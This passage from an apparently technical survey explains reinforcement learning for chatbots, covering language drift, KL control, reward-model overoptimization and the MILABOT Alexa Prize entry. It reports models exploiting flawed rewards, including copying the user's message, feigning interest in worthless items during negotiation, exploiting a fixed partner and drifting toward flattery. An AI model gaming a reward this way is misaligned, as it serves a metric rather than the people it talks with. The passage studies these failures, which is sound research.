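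The odd grammar doesn't increase the reward either, since "What did you say to me?" would get the same question reward as "where did you say to me?" Plots in both papers show that the policy moved away from the pretrained model quickly and continuously during training, so the chatbot's language did drift. In this case, the wrong value estimates probably caused the drift.

The 2020 ratings also suggest that the unconstrained chatbot was not exploiting its reward. Exploitation should at least produce a high reward, and by then 30% of the reward's weight was on avoiding repetition. Yet raters gave the chatbot 1.15 for diversity on a scale that starts at 1, against 4.05 for the pretrained model, so it had not inherited the repetition. The chatbot's fluency fell much less, from 3.83 to 2.85.

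The habit of asking questions comes from the reward, while the problems with length, grammar and repetition probably come mostly from wrong estimates. An unconstrained chatbot trained without the question term in its reward would show how much of the damage remains, but Jaques and colleagues applied the KL penalty to every chatbot they trained on a single reward.

### The chatbot that repeated the message

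Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) report a much clearer case of exploitation in *DialoGPT*, which trained transformers on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. To reduce dullness, they first removed replies made up almost entirely of very common three-word sequences, about 1% of the data. They then tried REINFORCE with the backward probability, which is the probability of the message given the reply, as the reward. The reward on validation data rose steadily, but the chatbot ended up simply repeating the person's message.

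The copies did make the message easy to predict, so the rewards were real and a network's value estimates cannot be to blame. The table shows what was missing by adding a copy of the message, with invented log-probabilities, to the generic and specific replies from the section on mutual information.

| Reply | Forward | Backward | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −2.0 | −5.5 | −3.75 |
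| Specific | −4.0 | −3.0 | −3.50 |
| Copy of the message | −14.0 | −0.1 | −7.05 |

If a reward uses only the backward probability, which is the probability of the previous message given the reply, a reply that copies the message scores far above the other replies. The forward probability, which is the probability of the reply given the message, ranks the copy last because people rarely answer by repeating what they have just read. Li and colleagues included both probabilities in their 2016 reward.

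Zhang and colleagues had not seen this failure with recurrent networks. They call the copying a locally optimal solution and suggest that transformers get stuck in such poor solutions because they can represent so much. But a probability cannot exceed 1, and a copy probably comes close to that, so copying may be nearly the best solution this reward allows. Transformers may instead copy more because copying is easier for them. A transformer has direct access to every word of the message, whereas a plain recurrent decoder has to rebuild the message from a summary. No experiment supports either explanation.

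The same score did not cause this damage when Zhang and colleagues used it only to choose among finished replies. They sampled 16 replies from the pretrained model and kept the one with the highest backward probability. The share of distinct word pairs in the output was 45.6%, compared with 26.3% for greedy search, and BLEU was slightly lower.

Reranking 16 samples and returning the best one can make any reply at most 16 times as likely. If the model copies the message once in 10,000 replies, reranking will return a copy at most 0.16% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. At the same initial rate, a model that samples a million replies during training will produce about 100 copies, and each copy gets a reward far above the baseline, which makes further copies more likely.

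### Bargaining chatbots and the "secret language"

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe language drift as a slow loss of grammar and meaning in agents that have learned from human text and then practise a task in simulation. The best-known example is a study of negotiation by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*

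Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations in which two people negotiated how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player saw only what the items were worth to them, 10 points in total. At the end both recorded the deal, and if the records differed, neither got any points. The researchers trained a recurrent network to imitate these conversations, then used REINFORCE, with the points as the reward, on negotiations between two programs.

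When both programs kept learning, their messages moved away from human language. If one program starts to use a phrase in an odd way and the other learns to respond to it, the odd use earns as many points as the normal one, so the reward doesn't push them back to normal use. Lewis and colleagues therefore trained one program against a fixed partner, the model that imitated people, which could not learn new uses. They also made one supervised update on human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates.

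These measures worked well. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts people's messages better, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, so the probability the model typically gave to a word a person wrote fell from about 18% to 17%. Lewis and colleagues note that part of the rise may come from different bargaining choices rather than worse language. When the model ranked 2,083 candidate messages, the correct human one placed slightly higher after reinforcement learning than before.

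The paper reports that one way of training spoiled the programs' English, so the researchers changed the training. In the summer of 2017, news stories presented this research as chatbots inventing a secret language that Facebook had to shut down. The programs earned points for items and got no reward for using English or for hiding anything from people. Showing that the drifted messages were a language would require evidence that one program's choices depended on the other's odd wording. The paper contains neither such a test nor a sample of the drifted text. The deception it documents took place in plain English. A program pretended to want an item that was worthless to it and later gave the item up as a concession.

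Keeping the partner fixed, however, let the program learn to exploit the partner, rather than the scoring rule. Against the simulated partner, reinforcement learning raised the program's average score from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people, the score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. The programs that aimed for points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who often walked away with nothing instead of accepting.

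Words can also drift from their usual meaning while the grammar stays intact. One version, which simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message, sometimes opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the human data that further bargaining rarely follows such openings.

### What a reward leaves out

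Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied programs that start with no human language. An answerer is given one of 64 objects, which differ in colour, shape and style. A questioner has to find out two of these attributes in two rounds of one-symbol messages. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and both programs get the same reward for a correct guess. The researchers trained the programs with REINFORCE on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

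| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each program had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that served as a code for the whole object. This fails on a new object because the programs have no code for it. The answerer used symbols that each stood for one property, such as a particular colour, only when it had few symbols and no memory. The programs got full marks on the training objects in all three settings, so the limits on vocabulary and memory, not the reward, determined whether a person could read the messages.

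Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had seen the same thing in pilot experiments. If the answerer had at least as many symbols as there were images, it could ignore the question and name the whole image with one symbol. For real photographs, they first trained both programs on human questions and answers to keep their language close to English. Reinforcement learning then moved the questioner away from human habits and toward questions that the answerer was good at answering, which made the conversations more informative.

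Experiments with invented symbols show that a task reward does not push models toward human language, but they don't show how fast a pretrained model loses it. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studies this with a translation game in which two programs communicate in a natural language. It reports that policy-gradient training without constraints led to drift and to flat, repetitive word use. Adding a language model's probability to the reward reduced the drift somewhat, but it led to overuse of common grammatical words and did not preserve meaning, so fluent text could still be wrong, like the false "Deal".

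The problem has returned in current language models. Many of them write out their reasoning and are then rewarded for a correct final answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) points out that this reward does not constrain the reasoning text, so the text can drift away from natural language, and that frontier models increasingly use odd and sometimes unreadable wording.

### When a wrong reward does harm

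If a reward omits some feature of good conversation, that feature can change freely during training. Two replies that differ only in the omitted feature receive the same reward, so which one becomes more common depends on chance. If the feature competes with something the reward includes, training will remove it, as it removed original replies from DialoGPT. The Daniel loop in Li and colleagues' 2016 experiment is another example.

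Whether a wrong reward does harm also depends on whether the policy can produce the replies that the reward overrates. The 2019 chatbot that learned from the question reward alone was penalized for departing from the pretrained model. The reward was as easy to exploit as before, and the chatbot did earn it, yet it came second among the single-reward chatbots and had the highest fluency score of them all. The penalty kept it from asking garbled questions, so it had to earn the reward with ordinary ones, which people liked.

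A chatbot can find more of the replies that its reward overrates as training continues, and probably as the model becomes more capable, so a constraint that is strong enough for a recurrent network may be too weak for a transformer. Some overrated replies are easy to find from the start. Flattery, for example, is fluent and common in human text, so keeping a chatbot close to ordinary language does little to prevent it.

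Researchers of the period limited how far training could take a chatbot in several ways:

- Interleaved supervised updates return to human conversations at regular intervals, as in the negotiation study and in Li and colleagues' adversarial training.
- A curriculum hands over to reinforcement learning gradually: Das and colleagues kept supervised training for the first nine of ten rounds, then reduced that number by one per epoch until none was left.
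- A fixed partner cannot adapt to odd language, though a chatbot can still learn that partner's weaknesses.
- In seeded iterated learning, Lu and colleagues copy the chatbot, train the copy briefly on the task, and then have the original imitate the copy's output.
- Learning only to rerank a pretrained model's utterances reduced drift in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), although it helps little when none of the sampled utterances suits the task.
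- A frozen decoder leaves the part of the model that writes the words unchanged, so that reinforcement learning affects only a choice made before the writing starts.
- KL control penalises departures from the pretrained model.

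## Penalising departure from the pretrained model: KL control

Reinforcement learning can overwrite what a pretrained chatbot has learned about language. To limit this, KL control keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model, called the prior, and penalises the policy during training according to its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior.

### Origins in control theory

KL control comes from stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering systems that also move at random. In 2007, Emanuel Todorov studied problems in which the controller is penalised for changing how a system would move on its own. The penalty is the divergence between the steered and unsteered movement, and it makes the equations for the best controller linear and much easier to solve. In 2012, Hilbert Kappen and colleagues treated such problems as probabilistic inference. The same year, Konrad Rawlik and colleagues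 derived a learning algorithm, Ψ-learning (Ψ is the Greek letter psi), in which the prior is the policy from the previous round of training, so that no round changes the policy much.

In *Sequence Tutor* (2016; conference version 2017), Jaques, Gu and colleagues instead used a neural network trained on data as the prior. They argued that hand-written rewards are usually incomplete, so a program should learn most of its behaviour from data and use rewards only to correct particular faults.

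### The best policy for a single choice

Suppose the chatbot makes one choice among whole replies $a$ to a fixed message. With prior $p$, policy $\pi$ and reward $r$, KL control maximises

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The constant $c$ sets how much reward it takes to justify a departure. A large $c$ keeps the policy near the prior, and a small $c$ lets the reward dominate. Writing out the divergence splits the penalty into two terms:

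$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log p(a)] + H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$$

The log-prior term favours replies to which the pretrained model gives high probability. The entropy term $H(\pi)$ favours spreading probability over several replies. The coherence score in Li and colleagues' 2016 reward resembled the log-prior term, but that reward had no entropy term.

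A short calculation gives the best policy. Define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(a)\, e^{r(a)/c}, \qquad Z = \sum_a p(a)\, e^{r(a)/c}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(a)/c + \log p(a) = \log \pi^*(a) + \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$L(\pi) = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is the prior with each reply's probability multiplied by $e^{r/c}$ and rescaled so the probabilities add up to one.

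### Three replies

In this invented example, the prior puts almost all its probability on two sensible replies, and a faulty reward formula scores an absurd reply highest.

| Reply | Prior | Reward | Best policy, c = 2 | Best policy, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Friendly | 0.299 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Absurd | 0.001 | 4 | 0.006 | 0.84 |

At $c = 2$, the weights before rescaling are 0.70, 0.299 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.493 and 0.001 × e² ≈ 0.007. Dividing each by their sum, 1.20, gives the probabilities in the table. The friendly reply becomes more likely and the ordinary one less likely, while the absurd reply stays rare. At $c = 0.4$, the weight of the absurd reply is 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22, which is much larger than the other weights.

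Without the entropy term, the chatbot would always give the reply with the highest value of $r/c + \log p$. At $c = 2$ that is the ordinary reply, which scores −0.36 against −0.71 for the friendly one, so the reward would have no visible effect.

Always giving the absurd reply incurs a KL penalty of log(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9 nats (units of the natural logarithm). At $c = 2$ its reward contributes only 4/2 = 2, which is less than the penalty, but at $c = 0.4$ it contributes 10, which is more. Raising $c$ only increases the size of the reward error needed to make the absurd reply likely. If the formula gave that reply 14 by mistake, its probability would be 48% even at $c = 2$. The penalty for always giving a particular reply can never exceed the logarithm of one over its prior probability, but the error in its reward can be as large as the formula allows.

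If the rewards lie within a range of width $B$, the best policy makes no reply more than $e^{B/c}$ times as likely as it was under the prior. In the example the width is 4, so the limit is about 7.4 at $c = 2$ and about 22,000 at $c = 0.4$. Similarly, reranking 16 sampled replies makes no reply more than 16 times as likely.

### From one reply to a sequence of words

A chatbot that chooses word by word has to take into account what can follow each word. Let $\Psi(s,a)$ stand for the value of word $a$ in state $s$, including its reward, its log-prior term and the value of everything that comes after it. The formula for a single choice then applies to the next word, with $\Psi$ in place of $r/c + \log p$. The best policy is proportional to $e^{\Psi(s,a)}$, and the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of these terms. Putting that value into the Bellman target gives

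$$\Psi^*(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi^*(s',a')}$$

This is a soft Bellman equation, in which the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over the next words. Because the probabilities sum to one and the logarithm of one is zero, $\Psi = \log p$ solves it when every reward is zero, which makes the policy equal to the prior.

Li and colleagues rejected Q-learning in 2016 because expected returns can differ from a language model's outputs by orders of magnitude. KL control also helps with this problem. A language model's scores before the softmax are its log-probabilities plus a constant for each position. Under KL control, these scores are therefore close to the correct values for zero reward, and training only has to add the effect of the reward.

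The prior also reduces overestimation. Let $G = \Psi - \log p$. The value of a state is then $\log \sum_a p(a \mid s)\, e^{G(s,a)}$, which weights every word by its prior probability. If the errors in $G$ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, they inflate this value by at most 0.5 on average, whatever the prior, because the average of $e^x$ over such errors $x$ is $e^{0.5}$. By comparison, an ordinary maximum over 20,000 equally worthless words was too high by 4.0.

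In the earlier example, the network overrates "zebra" at 8 and correctly values "plans" at 1. If the prior gives "plans" a probability of 0.2, "zebra" one in a million and the rest to words worth 0, the error raises the state's value only from 0.295 to 0.298. Jaques and colleagues attribute the benefit to replacing the hard maximum, but in this calculation most of it comes from the prior's weights. An error of more than about 14 on "zebra" would still outweigh a prior probability of one in a million.

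### Melodies and molecules

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues compared Q-learning, Ψ-learning and G-learning. Their Q-learning version adds $\log p$ to the reward but leaves out the entropy term. G-learning trains a network to produce only $G$ and multiplies $e^G$ by the prior's probabilities when choosing an action. Ψ-learning and G-learning have the same best policy in theory, so any difference between them comes from how the networks learn.

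The researchers first trained a recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs. They then turned advice from a composition textbook into rewards for things such as staying in key, starting on the key's home note, repeating short motifs and not repeating single notes too often. They set $c$ to 0.5 and generated 100,000 melodies from each model.

| | Pretrained | Q-learning with log-prior | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
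|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in overly repeated runs | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |

The penalty for an overly repeated note was 100, which becomes 200 nats when divided by $c = 0.5$. No prior probability can compensate for that. The reward for a melody with a single highest note was only 3, and melodies met that goal less often after training than before.

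A model trained on the rules alone, without the prior, chose notes to which the pretrained network gave an average log-probability of −3.65, about the same as random choice among the 38 possible actions (−3.64). All three KL-control models scored higher, so they kept some of what the network had learned from the songs.

Listeners compared pairs of melodies in 192 ratings. They preferred each of the three tuned models to the pretrained one, and preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning. The G-learning melodies were energetic but chaotic and still contained strings of repeated notes. Jaques and colleagues think the repetition occurs because the pretrained network strongly favours repeating notes and G-learning mixes that network's probabilities directly into the policy. The study gives no evidence that the entropy term helped, since Q-learning, which lacks it, did as well as Ψ-learning.

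In the second test, the network wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the rewards favoured valid molecules that resemble drugs and are easy to synthesise. Even with the KL penalty, the network exploited flaws in the rewards. It repeatedly produced the one-character molecule "N", or long chains of carbon atoms that scored unrealistically well on one measure, until the researchers added penalties against both.

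In the final version, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and the molecules became easier to synthesise. But a score for overall resemblance to drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although it was part of the reward. The trained model tended to generate simple molecules with many carbon atoms, which are more often valid and to which the prior already assigned high probability.

### What people thought of the tuned chatbots

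For dialogue, the prior was the chatbot's pretrained language model, and $c$ was 2. People rated chatbots that had been trained with each algorithm on the same recorded chats and combined reward. The table gives the total ratings. The two studies started from different pretrained models.

| Chatbot | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, untuned | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, discrete version | 10.58 | 10.17 |
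| Q-learning without a penalty | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| The same, with the lowest of five estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| KL control with an ordinary maximum | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| KL control with Ψ-learning | 14.67 | 11.30 |

KL control beat the other offline methods in both studies. When pooled, the KL-control chatbots were significantly better than the rest, though some individual gaps are uncertain. In 2020, for example, the Ψ-learning chatbot led batch-constrained Q-learning by 1.1 points, with intervals of 1.6 and 1.3 around the two totals. Neither study shows a difference between Ψ-learning and the ordinary maximum. A 2019 version whose prior was a weighted average of many pretrained models scored 14.44, so the more varied prior did not help either.

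The KL-control chatbots also drew more positive reactions in 2020, with human reward scores of 0.10 and 0.25, compared with −0.04 for the untuned model. Jaques and colleagues write that they reproduced this result with the 2019 starting model, but the KL-control chatbots scored only 0.01 and 0.03 in that test, compared with −0.05 for the untuned model. Q-learning with the lowest of five estimates also scored 0.03.

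People still rated every tuned chatbot below the pretrained model it started from, and KL control reduced the total by 3.9 to 4.7 points. The 2019 paper mentions only in a footnote that the tuned models improved on the pretrained model in people's reactions but not in the quality ratings. The figure of 18.59 comes from the appendix of the 2020 paper.

In 2020, the Ψ-learning chatbot scored 1.75 points below the pretrained model for diversity, its largest loss and more than a third of the total. It also scored 1.10 points lower for fluency, so the KL penalty only partly preserved ordinary language.

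Jaques and colleagues blamed incomplete rewards in 2019, and in 2020 they also blamed the small amount of data. The strength of the penalty is another possible cause. With a very large $c$, the policy would match the prior and presumably get the same rating. Both dialogue papers report results only for $c = 2$, so they do not show whether a larger value would have produced a chatbot that people liked better than the untuned one.

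### Why the penalty does not stop repetition

The penalty compares the policy with the prior separately at each point in the conversation. A repeated phrase is therefore penalised more only if the prior assigns it a lower probability the second time, and language models often assign a phrase a higher probability once it has appeared.

Suppose the prior gives a cheerful stock reply a probability of 5%, or 20% if the chatbot has just used it. If its reward is 3 higher than that of the alternatives, then at $c = 2$ its weight relative to theirs rises by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Its probability rises to 19% the first time and 53% right after the chatbot has used it. The chance of the chatbot giving it twice in a row rises from 1% to 10%.

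The entropy term does not prevent this, since it rewards variety only among the possible replies to one message. A chatbot that picks at random among fifty cheerful replies has high entropy at every turn, but a person who talks with it for an hour will see the same ones many times. Jaques and colleagues noticed their chatbots using more cheerful phrases, such as "glad", "excited" and "happy for you", and one published reply uses "i'm so excited" twice in one sentence.

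A reward term can discourage repetition if it is large enough, as it was in the music experiment. The 2020 dialogue reward penalised each repeated word with a weight of 0.15. If the researchers used raw counts, dividing by $c = 2$ gives a penalty of 0.075 nats per repeated word, which lowers the odds of the reply by about 7%. The corresponding penalty in the music experiment was 200 nats.

### Adoption in training on human preferences

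Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a much larger language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and credited Jaques and colleagues for it. People chose the best of four continuations of a text, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices. They then trained the language model by a policy-gradient method on

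$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ is the pretrained model and $\beta$ plays the part of $c$. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for including the penalty. It works as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is valid, since that model learned from samples of $\rho$. It also defines part of the task, because people judged only the style of the continuations and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep them coherent and on topic.

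Training runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different KL divergences from the prior, so the researchers often set a target divergence instead. They raised $\beta$ slightly whenever the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description, in continuations of 24 tokens. A divergence of 10 nats would allow a policy to always produce the same continuation, even one that the prior would produce only once in 22,000 samples.

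With 5,000 human choices for each task, people preferred the tuned model to the untuned one in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. These results look very different from the dialogue results, but people here judged the same quality that the reward measured and read short continuations instead of holding conversations. The training algorithm could also draw fresh samples. The result shows that KL control can change the style of a text without making it incoherent, but it gives little evidence about whether people would like the model better overall.

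Without the penalty, a model trained on a sentiment classifier produced strings of upbeat fragments such as "easily easily easily!" In another case, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Because the instructions told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write fluent text of that kind from any prompt, however innocent.

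The penalty also failed to prevent copying. On summarisation tasks, the tuned models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The untuned model already copied some of the time, so copying more often incurred only a small KL penalty. People preferred these copied summaries to ones written by humans, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect this was because raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

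### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) examined why the penalty is needed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They pointed out that the best policy under reward alone always gives the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect and the program has tried every possible text. They call this distribution collapse. It is a different problem from reward exploitation, because a chatbot that always gave the same reply would be a poor conversation partner even if the reply were excellent.

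They then prove that maximising reward with a KL penalty is the same as minimising the divergence from $\pi^*$, the target derived above. In Bayesian terms, the pretrained model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which means finding the distribution closest to a posterior we cannot compute directly.

KL control can fail because the reward is wrong, which makes the target policy bad, or because training does not reach the target. Ziegler and colleagues measured the second kind of failure in a test with a known reward. They estimated the best possible policy by drawing many continuations from the prior and weighting each one by $e^{r/\beta}$. Their trained policy fell well short of it after two million samples, and longer training closed most of the gap.

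Nobody made this check for the dialogue chatbots, so their low ratings could come from either failure. The check would be possible for rewards that depend only on the chatbot's words, but not for rewards based on users' laughter or sentiment, because the recorded conversations contain no reactions to newly sampled replies.

The Bayesian view also suggests targets that need no constant $c$. To stop a chatbot from cursing, a developer can take the prior, remove every reply with a curse and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In the example with three replies, removing the absurd one would give the other two probabilities of 0.7007 and 0.2993, almost the same as under the prior.

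Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models, because rewards without a divergence penalty lead to collapse, while methods that minimise other divergences work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. That supports keeping the prior in the objective, but developers still have to choose the evidence, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models can be wrong and exploitable. They also say that their theory does not yet explain other researchers' finding that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training.

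### How far from the prior

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested the penalty by training policies on weaker proxy reward models and scoring them with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the KL penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the researchers set it to zero in their other experiments.

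*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates the law from that work as

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the penalty weight. The true score starts at zero, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero when $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak. At that point the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, and the policy is no better than the model it started from. Beyond that it is worse.

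The 2024 study found that the same curve fits methods that learn from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. The curve had half the error of a quadratic one. Smaller models and those with a tighter KL budget also relied more on simple features such as answer length, so a strict penalty can push a model toward cruder ways of raising its reward.

If conversation ratings follow a similar curve, the chatbots of 2019 and 2020 were past the point where a model becomes worse than the prior. This is only a guess, because the experiments behind the law used neither recorded chats nor offline value estimates.

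Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use information theory to derive a new law that also includes the amount of preference data behind the proxy reward. They prove an upper bound on performance and give a procedure that reaches it. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the judgements, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for picking the best of several samples and for changing the policy itself. With little preference data, performance should peak at a small distance from the prior.

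### When errors in the reward are extreme

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a reward that is the sum of true usefulness and an error. If the error has light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, loosening the penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily useful. If the error has heavy tails, so that very large errors are less rare, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from.

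A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the prior gives one reply in a million an error of 1,000, and the policy raises the share of such replies to 1%. The average reward rises by 10, but the divergence is only about 0.08 nats. If the errors are heavy-tailed, one reply in a trillion might have an error of a million. Giving that reply 1% of the time raises the average reward by 10,000, with a divergence of about 0.22 nats. The other 99% of replies hardly change, so the chatbot is no better than before.

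With light tails, the errors might be 14 and 28 at the same two levels of rarity, and the gains would be 0.14 and 0.28. Departures this small would add little reward, so the policy has to get its reward in other ways.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future rewards may differ. Among the dialogue rewards, the sentiment score has a fixed range, so its error cannot have heavy tails. A raw count of words or laughs is riskier because it has no upper limit.

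Michael Cohen and colleagues criticised the choice of prior in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). They consider a prior trained to predict the behaviour of a trustworthy person. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor is uncertain and must assign some probability to behaviour that the person would never choose. A policy can then adopt such behaviour while its divergence from the predictor stays small. They prove this for an idealised Bayesian predictor and say that current systems are too weak to show the failure in full.

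In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues derive a limit on reward exploitation that uses the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a)^2/p(a) - 1$, instead of the KL divergence. They apply it to how often a policy reaches each situation as well as to its choices there. Raising the share of the one-in-a-million reply to 1% gives a KL penalty of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared penalty of about 100. If the policy always gives the absurd reply with a prior probability of 0.001, the KL penalty is 6.9 nats and the chi-squared penalty is 999. They report that their penalty limited exploitation better than the usual one in four test settings, one of which was training a language model on human preferences.

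## Choosing a whole reply or a type of reply as the action

KL control lets the reward change how a chatbot picks its words and penalises the changes. Some researchers instead used reinforcement learning only to pick among finished replies or to decide what type of reply to give, and left the writing to a separate part of the system that the reward did not train. The set of options a policy can choose from, called its action space, determines how many options it has to compare, how many decisions it makes in a conversation, and whether training can damage the chatbot's language.

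### The same conversation with three action spaces

Suppose a chatbot gives five ten-word replies and earns a reward when the person then says they enjoyed the chat. The table compares a policy that picks each word from a vocabulary of 20,000, one that picks among 22 complete replies, and one that picks among seven types of reply.

| | Words | Finished replies | Types of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
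| Options per decision | 20,000 | 22 | 7 |
| Decisions in the conversation | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Possible sequences of choices | about 10²¹⁵ | about 5.2 million | 16,807 |
| Share of the reward that reaches the first decision, with a discount of 0.9 | 0.6% | 66% | 66% |
| Overestimate of the best option's value | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Can training damage the language? | Yes | No | Not if the part that writes the reply stays fixed |

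The overestimates rest on the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for 20,000 words.

Larger actions also make recorded conversations easier to reuse. In the earlier example of a ten-word reply, the probability ratios of the words multiplied to a weight of 58. A policy that picks whole replies has only one ratio per reply, so a reply that becomes 1.5 times as probable gets a weight of 1.5.

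These benefits depend on which parameters the reward can change, so describing the whole reply as the action is not enough to get them. Li and colleagues described it that way in 2016, but their reward still changed the parameters of the decoder that wrote the words.

### Picking among finished replies

In 2016, Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots to talk about popular topics with users of its voice assistant. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, the entry from Montreal.

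MILABOT had 22 response models, most of which filled in templates or looked up existing text. The template models included a version of the 1960s program Eliza. Others took their replies from Reddit threads, readers' comments on news articles, a list of about 2,500 facts or the results of a web search. One generated follow-up questions word by word. When a person mentioned having two rabbits, the candidates included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", a fact about the names for male and female rabbits, "Hmm. Nope, never heard of it" and "bye doggie".

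A few replies, such as the chatbot's answer to a question about its name, took precedence. Otherwise, a neural network scored each candidate reply using 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate, such as the words they shared and which model had produced the reply. The candidates changed at every turn, so the network could not have one fixed output per action, as a network that plays a video game can.

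Serban and colleagues trained this network in five ways:

- Crowd ratings: crowdworkers rated candidate replies from 1 to 5, giving about 200,000 labels, and the network learned to predict them. The other four methods started from this network.
- Predicted user scores: users could score a conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. A small model learned to predict this score from 4,340 conversations, and the network learned to match its predictions.
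- REINFORCE on recorded conversations, with the users' scores as the reward.
- REINFORCE on recorded conversations, with the predicted scores as the reward.
- Q-learning in simulated conversations.

To train with REINFORCE on users' scores, the researchers divided each score equally among the chatbot's replies, then set the reward to zero for any reply that drew a negative response. In a conversation with ten replies and a score of 4, each reply earned 0.4, or zero if the user's next message was, for example, angry. The researchers weighted each reply by its own probability ratio alone, although the exact method multiplies the ratios of all replies up to that point. This made the estimates less noisy but biased.

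The simulation described the state of a conversation by the type of the user's last message, its sentiment and whether it was generic, which gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 states. At each step, the simulation drew a recorded conversation that matched the current state. The policy picked a reply to it, and the network trained on crowd ratings supplied a reward between −2 and 2. Another model then predicted the next state, and the simulation drew a new recorded conversation to match, so it did not have to generate the user's messages.

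The messages were therefore real, but the subject could jump from rabbits to politics between one turn and the next, so the policy could not learn to develop a topic. Replies also had a limited effect on the next state. The model that predicted the next state from the conversation, the reply and its rating had a perplexity of 19.5, compared with 23.9 for a model that used only the frequency of each state.

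### What the live tests show

Users got one of the policies at random when they started a conversation. Serban and colleagues counted only each user's first rated conversation. The table shows the average score with its 95% confidence interval and, in brackets, the average number of utterances by both sides. The hand-written rule used an answer from a question-answering service when there was one and a template otherwise.

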